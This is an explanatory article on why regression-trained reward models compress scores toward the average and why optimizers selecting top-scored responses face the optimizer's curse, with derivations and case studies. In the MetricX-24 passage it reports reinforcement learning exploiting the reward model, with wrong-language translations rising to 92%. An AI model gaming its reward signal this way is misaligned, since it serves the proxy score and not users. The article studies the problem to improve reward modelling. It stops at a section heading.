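# Why regression-trained reward models misjudge the extreme behaviours optimizers seek

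## What is a regression-trained reward model, and what does an optimizer do with it?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train large language models on qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact in a condolence letter. Having people grade every response produced during training would be far too slow, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and use it to grade the rest. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher grades.

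The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes reward models as proxy objectives. The true reward is the quality that the reward model should predict, and the predicted reward is the number it returns. Only the predicted reward is available during training.

### Fitting a reward model by regression

Regression means fitting a function to numerical labels. For chat models the labels are ratings. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators score each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the network that learns from these scores. A language model processes the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns its internal representation of the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a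 number for each attribute. A simpler version outputs helpfulness alone. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize the mean squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-r_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ a response to it, $r_i$ the human rating and $\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$ the predicted reward, and the sum runs over all N rated responses. A prediction that misses by one point adds 1 to the sum and one that misses by three adds 9, so large misses count heavily. But each example contributes only one term, so a kind of response that makes up one in 10,000 of the rated examples supplies one ten-thousandth of the terms. Where the network cannot distinguish the responses in a group, predicting their average rating, the conditional mean, minimizes the expected loss.

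The other main kind of reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Training depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, whereas in a regression model it is a predicted rating.

### Which reward models learn this way

Reward models for chat models are usually trained on comparisons. Lambert calls this the most common kind, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of two dominant designs, alongside generative reward models, which produce a judgment in words. NVIDIA has also moved from regression towards these two designs. Its Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was a regression model, but the best reward model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues reported later in 2024 was trained on comparisons,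 starting from the weights of a regression model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes comparison-trained and generative successors.

Regression is still in use, though. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) notes that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and another regression model, ArmoRM, had both topped RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for studying the internals of reward models, still lists both among production models. Newer systems also use regression. *Pragma-VL* (2026), for example, fits separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness by squared error, for a model that handles both images and text.

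The clearest current example is MetricX, Google's family of models for scoring machine translations. Its most reliable training labels come from professional translators who mark the errors in a text. A minor error generally adds 1 to the score and a major error adds 5, so a flawless translation scores 0. For years, the worst possible score was 25. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter network fitted to such ratings with a squared-error loss. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents the next version, which puts a regression layer on top of Gemma 3, one of Google's open language models.

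Google built MetricX to evaluate translation systems and then used it to train one. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team used both standard optimizers against MetricX-24: it generated many candidate translations and kept those with the best scores, and it applied reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n

Both methods start from a base policy, which is the language model before optimization. For any prompt, the base policy assigns a probability to every possible response and generates a response by sampling from that distribution.

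Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the response with the highest predicted reward. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses toward those the reward model scores highly. KL divergence measures the size of this shift. It is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero nats when the two policies are identical. At one nat, the optimized policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as likely under it as under the base policy.

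For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, and the derivation is short. Rank all possible responses by predicted reward and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, weighted by base probability. A single draw from the base policy lands evenly across that range. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so the winner's position has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

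$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 10,000 it is 9.210 − 1.000, or about 8.21 nats. Divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so 625 times as many samples produce only four and a half times the divergence. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 draws sits at the 94th percentile of predicted reward, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 at the 99.99th. TranslateGemma's developers drew 128 candidates per source text for their training data, and choosing the single best of 128 corresponds to 3.86 nats.

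Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-n always picks the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is close to exact when each response is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

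### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely next time. Left alone, this process can carry the policy arbitrarily far from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance. Writing $\pi_0$ for the base policy and $\pi$ for the policy in training, the objective is

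$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[\hat r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues also give:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with predicted reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β sets how many points of predicted reward are subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base policy. A large β keeps the policy near the base policy, and as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates all its probability on the responses with the highest predicted reward.

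This can happen abruptly. Suppose that for some prompt nearly every response has a predicted reward of 3, but one odd kind of response, with a base probability of one in 10,000, has a predicted reward of 5. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces the odd kind about 0.5% of the time. At β = 0.25 the share is 23%, and at β = 0.125 it is 99.9%. Actual training only approximates the formula, because it updates a network from a finite number of samples, but the formula gives the policy that would maximize the objective.

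Best-of-n depends only on the order of the predicted rewards, so doubling all of them doesn't change which sample it selects. The KL-penalized optimum also depends on the size of the gaps between them, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

The results of optimizing against such a model vary a good deal. TranslateGemma's developers combined MetricX-24 with four other reward signals, and professional translators preferred the largest resulting model to the unmodified Gemma 3 in seven of ten language pairs. They rated the two about equal in both pairs with German as the target, and rated the new model worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on MetricX-24 alone, with a small KL penalty, and the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.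 MetricX-24 receives the source text and the translation but not the language the user asked for, so a fluent translation into Korean can earn a high score even when the user requested another language. Better fitting to the same inputs would not have fixed this. Google added the target language to the inputs of MetricX-25.

### The tail, and two distortions

If we sample many responses from the base policy and plot a histogram of their rewards, most fall in the middle and few fall near either end. The tail consists of responses that are rare under the base policy and have either very high reward (the upper tail) or very low reward (the lower tail). A bizarre response of middling quality is rare but is not in the tail. Rarity depends on the base policy, so a proof that a weak model would produce once in a million attempts may be routine for a stronger one.

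An optimizer moves probability into the upper tail of predicted reward. Unless the reward model is perfect, that tail can contain different responses from the upper tail of true reward. Suppose human raters would give a 1 to the odd kind of response from earlier, which has a predicted reward of 5. The squared error on each such response is 16. If these responses are as rare in the rating data as under the base policy, they add 16/10,000, or 0.0016, to the mean squared error. Ordinary disagreement among raters might already make that error about 0.5, so nobody would notice the increase in a validation score. Best-of-16 would draw such a response on about one prompt in 600. Best-of-10,000 would draw at least one on 63% of prompts, and would select one whenever it did.

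Regression models do miss rare kinds of failure in this way. Juraska and colleagues tested a version of MetricX-24 trained only on human ratings of real translations, first scores from mostly non-expert raters and then professional translators' error ratings. Some types of bad translation hardly appear in those data. When the model compared an acceptable translation with an empty string, it ranked the translation higher in just 51% of cases, which is close to chance. Adding a small proportion of artificial examples to the training data raised this to 94%. The fix worked because the developers already knew which examples to add, but an optimizer that searches thousands of candidates can find failures that nobody has listed.

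Squared error mainly measures accuracy on responses that are common in the data, but the optimizer selects uncommon ones. A reward model can therefore have a low average error and still be a poor guide for the optimizer. Two separate distortions contribute to this problem.

One distortion, called compression, is that the model's predictions for responses with extreme true rewards tend to lie nearer the average. A superb response that deserves a 5 might get a 4.2, and a dreadful one that deserves a 1 might get a 1.9. The other distortion, called the optimizer's curse, is that responses an optimizer selects for their high predicted rewards tend to have lower true rewards than predicted. For example, a selected response with a predicted reward of 4.6 might be worth 3.9.

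Compression and the optimizer's curse can both hold because they describe different groups of responses. The reward model tends to score the truly best responses too low, which is compression, while the responses it scores highest tend to be worse than their scores, which is the optimizer's curse.

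## Why does squared-error fitting pull predictions toward the average?

Squared-error fitting would compress scores toward the average even if a reward model had unlimited training data and made the best possible use of it. Suppose a reward model grades mathematical proofs, and half of the long, confident ones are correct and deserve a 5, while the other half contain a subtle error and deserve a 1. If the model can't detect the error, it has to give both kinds the same score. Giving them all a 5 is right half the time and four points off the other half, so the average squared error is 8. Giving them all a 3 is always two points off, so the average squared error is 4. Training therefore moves the score toward 3, even though none of these proofs deserves a 3.

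### The conditional mean

The general argument takes a few lines. Let T be the true reward, Z everything about the prompt and response that the network can use, and f(Z) its prediction. Write m(Z) for the conditional mean, the average true reward among responses with the same Z. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(T-f)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(T-m)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(m-f)^2\bigr]+2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(T-m)(m-f)\bigr].$$

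The last term is zero, because among responses with the same Z the factor m − f is constant and T − m averages to zero. Of the other two, only the middle term depends on the prediction f, and it reaches its minimum of zero when f = m. So the conditional mean minimizes expected squared error.

Developers fit reward models to human ratings, which contain errors. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) describes the same situation in essay-grading software, where each rater's score is the essay's true score plus an error, and squared-error training estimates the expected score given the essay. If the errors average zero for every kind of response, the expected rating given a response equals the expected true reward. Random disagreement among raters therefore does not compress the ideal prediction. But if raters share a habit of avoiding 1s and 5s, their ratings are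 compressed, and an accurate model's predictions will be too.

### Explained and unexplained variance

The true reward is the sum of the conditional mean m and a remainder T − m. The two are uncorrelated, again because the remainder averages zero for every Z, so their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(m(Z)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid Z)\bigr].$$

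The left-hand side is the variance of the true rewards. The right-hand side is the sum of the variance that the inputs explain, which is also the variance of the ideal predictions, and the variance that the inputs leave unexplained. Unless the inputs completely determine the true reward, the unexplained part is positive, so the ideal predictions vary less than the true rewards. R² is the explained share of the variance. At an R² of 0.75, the standard deviation of the ideal predictions is 87% of that of the true rewards, and at an R² of 0.25 it is half.

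A reward model reads every token of a response, so the unexplained part comes mostly from facts that the network can't get from the text, such as whether a cited article exists, and from facts that a better network could have worked out. Sometimes the developers also leave out an input. MetricX-24, for example, does not receive the language the user asked for, so its ideal score for a translation is an average over the languages users might have requested.

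Compression toward the average should weaken as the network gets more information, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compares the scores a reward model produces at each token with the same model's score for the complete response. Early in a response, the running score was below the final score for responses that annotators had preferred and above it for those they had rejected. Both gaps narrowed as the model processed more of the response. The running scores failed a stricter test of whether they were exact conditional means, so the theory describes them only approximately.

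### The two slopes

Confusion about compression often comes from mixing up two regression lines. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. For ideal predictions, the covariance of T and m is just Var(m), because the remainder T − m is uncorrelated with m. This gives

$$\text{predictions on truth: }\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}=R^2,\qquad \text{truth on predictions: }\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)}=1.$$

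If a developer groups responses by their true reward and plots the average prediction for each group, the line has slope R², so it is flatter than the diagonal. The best responses get predictions that are too low and the worst get predictions that are too high, a pattern called compression. If the developer instead groups the same responses by predicted reward and plots the average true reward, the line lies on the diagonal, so responses with a predicted reward of 4 have an average true reward of 4. This second plot, made with responses from the base policy, is the calibration curve.

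So an ideal model underrates the best responses but not the ones it scores highest. An optimizer selects by predicted reward, so the calibration curve is the more relevant of the two plots.

For any set of predictions, the two slopes multiply to the squared correlation between prediction and truth. Both can equal 1 only if the correlation is perfect. A method that raises the slope of predictions on truth without raising the correlation must therefore lower the slope of truth on predictions.

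### A Gaussian example

Let the true reward T follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network sees only a noisy signal X = T + E, where the noise E is independent of T and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of T and X is 1 and the variance of X is 2, so the conditional mean is

$$m(X)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}\,X=\frac{X}{2}.$$

The best prediction is half the signal, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Using the full signal gives an error of 1, the same as predicting 0 every time.

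Responses that are truly worth 3 have signals that average 3, so their predictions average 1.5. A prediction of 3 would require a signal of 6, and a response worth 3 gets a signal that high only about once in 740 times. But responses with a prediction of 1.5 all have a signal of 3, and they are worth 1.5 on average.

Both averages are correct because great responses are rare. A signal of 3 can come from a response worth 3 with no noise, or from a response worth 1.5 with noise of +1.5. The second combination is about 9.5 times as likely, since rewards near 1.5 are much more common than rewards near 3. Predictions are therefore less spread out than true rewards, and the difference is large in the tail. About one response in 740 has a true reward above 3, but only about one in 90,000 has a predicted reward above 3.

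Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation or regression dilution. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, Ting (2024) found that simulated linear regressions matched the theoretical shrinkage exactly. Quadratic and cubic fits shrank more than an approximate formula predicted once the noise was larger than the spread of the inputs. A sequel, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), gives an attenuation factor of 0.50 when the input noise is as large as the spread of the true inputs, as in the example here, and about 0.90 when it is a third as large. In that analysis, the shrinkage depends on errors in the inputs, not the labels. Collecting more examples, or cleaner labels for the same inputs, would therefore not remove it.

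Both papers treat attenuation as a bias, which makes sense for a scientist who wants to know how the true input relates to the outcome. But a reward model has only the noisy signal to predict from, and shrunken predictions are the most accurate ones it can make from that signal.

### Extra shrinkage from limited data and regularization

So far we have assumed that the network predicts the conditional mean exactly. In practice it has to estimate that mean from a limited number of ratings, and shrinking noisy estimates toward the average usually lowers their total error.

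In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein gave a famous demonstration. Suppose we want to estimate p unknown quantities and have one measurement $x_i$ of each, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measurement. James and Stein multiply every measurement by a common factor:

$$\hat\mu_i=\Bigl(1-\frac{p-2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\Bigr)x_i.$$

The Gaussian example shows where the factor comes from. If the unknown quantities followed a normal distribution with mean zero and variance A, the ideal factor would be A/(A+1), or 1 − 1/(A+1). We don't know A, but we can estimate it from the measurements, because their variance is A + 1. The fraction in the formula is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A+1). With twelve measurements whose squares add up to 20, the factor is 1 − 10/20, so every estimate is half its measurement.

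James and Stein proved that for three or more quantities, their estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. But this guarantee applies only to the total. Suppose eleven of the twelve quantities are 0 and the other is 4. The squared measurements add up to about 28, so the factor is about 0.64 and the estimate for the extreme quantity is about 2.6. The estimates for the other eleven gain enough accuracy to outweigh the loss on the extreme one.

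Researchers use related methods to adjust the output of predictive models. *PEBS* (2026) fits a line for each human rater that converts a reward model's output into that rater's scores from 0 to 100, then shrinks the fitted slopes and offsets. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) correct predictions for groups of people. They show that fully removing each group's estimated bias can make the remaining biases more uneven, because it overcorrects small and noisy groups, so they shrink the correction when the evidence for it is weak.

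Regularization builds shrinkage into the fitting itself. Ridge regression is the simplest case. It fits a linear prediction, $w^\top z$, to labels $r_i$, and adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(w^\top z_i-r_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Measure inputs and labels from their averages, and choose axes along which the training inputs are uncorrelated. The problem then separates into one small problem per direction. If $v_j$ is the variance of the inputs along direction j and $c_j$ their covariance with the labels, the part of the objective that involves the weight $w_j$ is $v_jw_j^2-2c_jw_j+\lambda w_j^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

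$$w_j=\frac{c_j}{v_j+\lambda}=\frac{v_j}{v_j+\lambda}\cdot\frac{c_j}{v_j}.$$

Without the penalty, the weight would be $c_j/v_j$. Ridge regression multiplies this weight by variance/(variance + penalty), so it shrinks weights most in the directions that vary least in the training data. At a penalty of 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%.

In a reward model, this shrinkage affects rare features most. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an invented citation, which lowers the true reward by 2 points. A yes-or-no feature this rare has a variance of about 0.001. If it is unrelated to the other inputs, the same penalty shrinks its weight to about 1% of the proper value, so the predicted reward falls by 0.02 points instead of 2. This adds almost nothing to the average error on the training data, but it matters a good deal once a policy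 routinely invents citations. Rescaling every input to the same variance would protect single features but not combinations. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, their difference varies little, so the weight on that difference still shrinks heavily.

Developers of neural networks often use weight decay, a similar penalty, and stop training early. Early stopping has a comparable effect in a linear model that starts from zero weights. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the steps are small, the weight along a direction of variance v reaches a fraction $1-e^{-sv}$ of its full value, where s is the step size times the number of steps. At s = 10, the weight reaches essentially its full value along a direction with variance 1, but only 9.5% of it along a direction with variance 0.01. A deep network doesn't follow either formula exactly, and one that starts from a pretrained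 language model may already represent features that the ratings barely cover.

Shrinkage of this kind can also move the slope of true reward on predicted reward away from 1. If a single input with variance 1 determined the reward completely, a ridge penalty of 0.1 would make every prediction 9% too small, and the slope would be 1.1. With too little regularization, the network fits noise in its training sample, so its predictions spread too widely and the slope on new data falls below 1. The ideal prediction has a slope of exactly 1, but a fitted model may not, so developers have to check how close it is.

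### Compression measured in satellite wealth maps

The most complete measurement comes from outside language modeling. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained networks to predict the wealth of African communities from Landsat satellite images, each covering an area 6.72 kilometers on each side. The data include about 69,000 survey clusters of 20 to 30 households. Each cluster has a score from 0 to 100 on the International Wealth Index, which reflects household assets, and the average score is about 33. They split the clusters into five parts, trained on three, used one for calibration and tested on the last, rotating the roles.

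With squared-error training, R² on the test clusters was between 0.74 and 0.76. The slope of predictions on truth averaged 0.79, close to R², as the theory implies. That line predicts about 63 for a cluster that truly scored 71, two standard deviations above the average. The networks overestimated wealth in poor places and underestimated it in rich ones. By the product rule, the slope of truth on predictions was about 0.95, so the predictions were only slightly too spread out for their accuracy.

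Compression is a real problem for what Pettersson and colleagues want to do, which is to estimate whether aid projects make places richer. If every difference in wealth shrinks by a fifth, so does the estimated effect of the aid. They tested two corrections that need no new survey data:

- The linear correction fits a line, prediction = k × truth + constant, on the calibration clusters and then inverts it, subtracting the constant from each prediction and dividing by k.
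- The Tweedie correction, named after a formula from empirical Bayes statistics, adjusts each prediction according to the estimated noise and to how common predictions of nearby values are.

In simulations with known treatment effects, the predictions had an R² of about 0.5, and the estimated effects rose by only 0.535 for each unit of true effect. The linear correction raised this slope to 1.008 and cut the average error of the estimated effects from 0.48 to 0.05. The Tweedie correction gave a slope of 0.995 and an average error of 0.04. Prediction-powered inference, which needs fresh labels, gave a slope of 0.985 but an average error of 0.19 when 10% of the cases were labelled.

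The gains on real data were smaller. For average wealth by district, the Tweedie correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 index points. In districts with at least 100 clusters, the slope reached 0.99. When the team estimated the effects of actual aid projects, the average gap between estimates based on predicted wealth and those based on surveyed wealth fell from 0.69 to 0.57 points. For national averages, the linear correction also narrowed the gap between predicted and surveyed wealth.

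A developer might want to apply the linear correction to a reward model so that excellent responses get excellent scores. In the Gaussian example, the slope of predictions on truth is 0.5, so the correction doubles every prediction and brings back the raw signal. A compromise would stretch the predictions only until they vary as much as the truth. *NaiAD* (2026), a dataset for research on advertising in language model output, similarly rescales machine-made quality scores to match the mean and variance of human ones, because squared-error calibration pulls extreme scores toward the average.

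| Score given to signal X | Average score when true reward is 3 | Average true reward when score is 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X/2, the ideal prediction | 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| X/√2, which varies as much as the truth | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.59 |
| X, after the linear correction | 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

All three scores rank the responses in the same order, so best-of-n would choose the same response with any of them. They differ in whether we can take a high score at face value, and with the linear correction we can't. That correction works for aid projects because averaging over many places cancels most of the noise, but a single response's score keeps all of it.

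The same trade-off appears in the satellite data. Pettersson and colleagues also trained networks with a modified loss that penalizes the largest average error in any fifth of the wealth range. This raised the slope of predictions on truth to 0.99, but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. If the average prediction matched the average true wealth, the slope of truth on predictions was only about 0.76, so places with very high predicted wealth were usually less wealthy than predicted.

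### Automated judges

In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (November 2026), Agrawal and Mamidi also measured compression in three models that score text without writing an explanation. These judges are not regression-trained reward models. The developer of one of them, Jev, describes training it by reinforcement learning. Each judge scored 1,500 texts on each of three qualities, and the researchers compared the scores with average human ratings. The table gives the slope of judge scores on human ratings and, in brackets, the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human ratings.

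| Judge | Humor of edited headlines | Helpfulness of responses | Relevance of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.20 (0.58) | 0.46 (0.98) | 0.42 (1.10) |
| Clef Flash | 0.48 (0.89) | 0.20 (0.70) | 0.26 (0.70) |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.26 (0.68) | 0.56 (0.94) | 0.22 (0.62) |

Jev's humor scores are the clearest case of compression, with a slope of 0.202. Jev placed 59% of the headlines in the middle fifth of the scale, where only 20% of the human averages fell. Its relevance scores varied slightly more than the human ratings, so their spread shows no compression. The other two judges' relevance scores did bunch together.

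A low slope alone doesn't show that a judge avoids extreme scores. Jev's relevance scores are widely spread, but their slope is 0.42 because they correlate weakly with the human ratings, at 0.38. Its humor scores have a correlation of about 0.35. An ideal predictor with that correlation would have a slope of 0.12 and a standard deviation 35% of the human one. Jev's humor scores vary less than the human ratings, but still more than their accuracy justifies. When Jev scores one headline a full point higher for humor than another, human raters put the difference at about 0.6 points on average.

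Errors in the human ratings also exaggerate compression. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared eleven AI judges with human graders on 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. But some of the essays with the highest human scores had a generous grader, and a judge that scored those correctly would still look too harsh. The paper therefore treats its figures as upper bounds on the compression.

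### Regression-trained reward models

A limited literature search found no published slope of predictions on truth for a regression-trained language reward model, though it may have missed one. The nearest evidence is for video reward models. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores of six such models, some of which end in a regression layer, against human ratings. Most of the models' scores fell in a narrow range or were shifted up or down. For example, VideoReward and one version of VideoScore placed most videos near the low end. Only Q-Scorer spread its scores broadly. The models' different scales were converted to a common one for the plots, which affects how wide each distribution looks, and the paper reports no slopes for the six. An ideal predictor with limited information would also produce a narrow histogram.

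*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models for language, three of them trained on ratings. Keeping only the highest-scoring 30% of responses raised average human-rated helpfulness from 2.83 to between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. The scores therefore carry information about quality, but this test depends only on their order, so it can't detect compression toward the average.

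An experiment on COMET, a family of models that score translations, comes closer to showing this pull. COMET's developers train it to minimize mean squared error against human scores (*COMET-poly*, 2025). In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German training examples and retrained the model. Its average score for the same German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. For English to Chinese, removing the lowest quarter raised the average from 0.770 to 0.789, and removing the highest quarter lowered it to 0.751. Removing examples changed the average human score in the training data, and the fit pulls predictions toward that average. Part of the rise may also come from the model being worse at recognizing bad translations after seeing fewer of them.

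Zouhar and colleagues also gave COMET empty translations, which should score 0. The version that also reads a reference translation gave them average scores between 0.32 and 0.39, depending on the languages. The training data probably contained no empty translations, so the model was extrapolating, and these high scores may not reflect compression. To measure compression properly, a developer would need typical responses with several independent ratings each, to separate rater error from the model's own. NVIDIA has released the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, so developers could compute both slopes for any reward model with public weights.

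## Why do the highest-scoring choices disappoint, and does shrinkage prevent it?

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis. An option gets the highest estimate partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be positive, which adds nothing to its true value. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

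Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. It rises from 0.56 with two options to 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with 1,000, because a larger set is more likely to contain an extreme error.

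The general proof is short. Let $V_i$ be the estimate of option i and $T_i$ its true value, let k be the option with the highest estimate and let b be the truly best option. Then $V_k\ge V_b$ and $T_k\le T_b$, so

$$V_k-T_k\;\ge\;V_b-T_b.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because b doesn't depend on the errors and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so the average disappointment can't be negative, and it is positive if k is sometimes a worse option than b. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or independent errors.

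The curse weakens when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit noise. Their 2006 figures for the disappointment, which Ben-Haim's notes still show, were too low because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the right ones:

| Gap between options (Δ) | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
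|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the best option wins 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still more than half a standard deviation. Even the best option is more likely to win when its error is favorable.

Errors that all the options share do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is half a point too high on average. If the two errors are always equal, its average error is zero. Only errors that differ between responses can change which one best-of-n picks, so a reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount doesn't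 affect the choice.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes the estimate too high but doesn't imply a bad decision. When all three options are worth 0, choosing the one with the highest estimate is as good as choosing any other, but it is a mistake to expect 0.85 from it.

### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good such options tend to be before anyone analyzes them. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates. The result for each option is a posterior distribution, and the decision maker ranks the options by its mean. If true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a score x contains independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

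$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid x]=m_0+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m_0).$$

With a mean of 0 and both variances equal to 1, this is x/2, the ideal prediction in the earlier Gaussian example.

To see why the disappointment vanishes, write V for all the estimates together and $M_i=\mathbb{E}[T_i\mid V]$ for the posterior mean of option i. Once we know V, we know which option k the decision maker will choose, so

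$$\mathbb{E}[T_k-M_k\mid V]=\mathbb{E}[T_k\mid V]-M_k=0.$$

This holds for every V, so it also holds on average. The argument works for any method of choosing that uses only the estimates. Choosing the highest posterior mean also maximizes the expected true value, as the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves. Any other choice j based on the same estimates has an expected true value of $M_j$, which can't exceed the highest posterior mean.

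Unbiased estimates disappoint because they are right on average among options with the same true value, but the decision maker knows only the estimates. Shrunken estimates avoid this because they are posterior means, which are right on average among options with the same estimates. The same property is why an ideal reward model has a calibration curve on the diagonal.

The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose true rewards and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, but the analyst assumes 3 for the rewards. The formula then multiplies scores by 0.9 instead of 0.5. An option with a score of 4 gets a prediction of 3.6 but is worth 2 on average, so most of the disappointment remains.

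Tweedie's formula avoids the need to specify a prior. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studied it as a correction for exactly this problem. Let p(x) be the density of scores, which is the prior density g blurred by the noise:

$$p(x)=\int g(t)\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-t)^2/2\sigma^2}\,dt.$$

Differentiating with respect to x multiplies the integrand by $(t-x)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by p(x) then turns the integral into an average over the posterior distribution, which gives

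$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid x]=x+\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x).$$

If scores become rarer as x increases, the derivative is negative and the formula lowers the score. In the Gaussian example the scores have variance 2, so the derivative of log p(x) is −x/2 and the result is again x/2. The analyst needs only the size of the noise and the distribution of scores. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists estimate that distribution from measured effects across the whole genome. This is an empirical Bayes method, which means that the prior, or as much about it as the correction requires, is estimated from the data. But p(x) is hardest to estimate in the upper tail, where there are few scores, and an optimizer selects from that tail.

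### Best-of-1,000 with and without shrinkage

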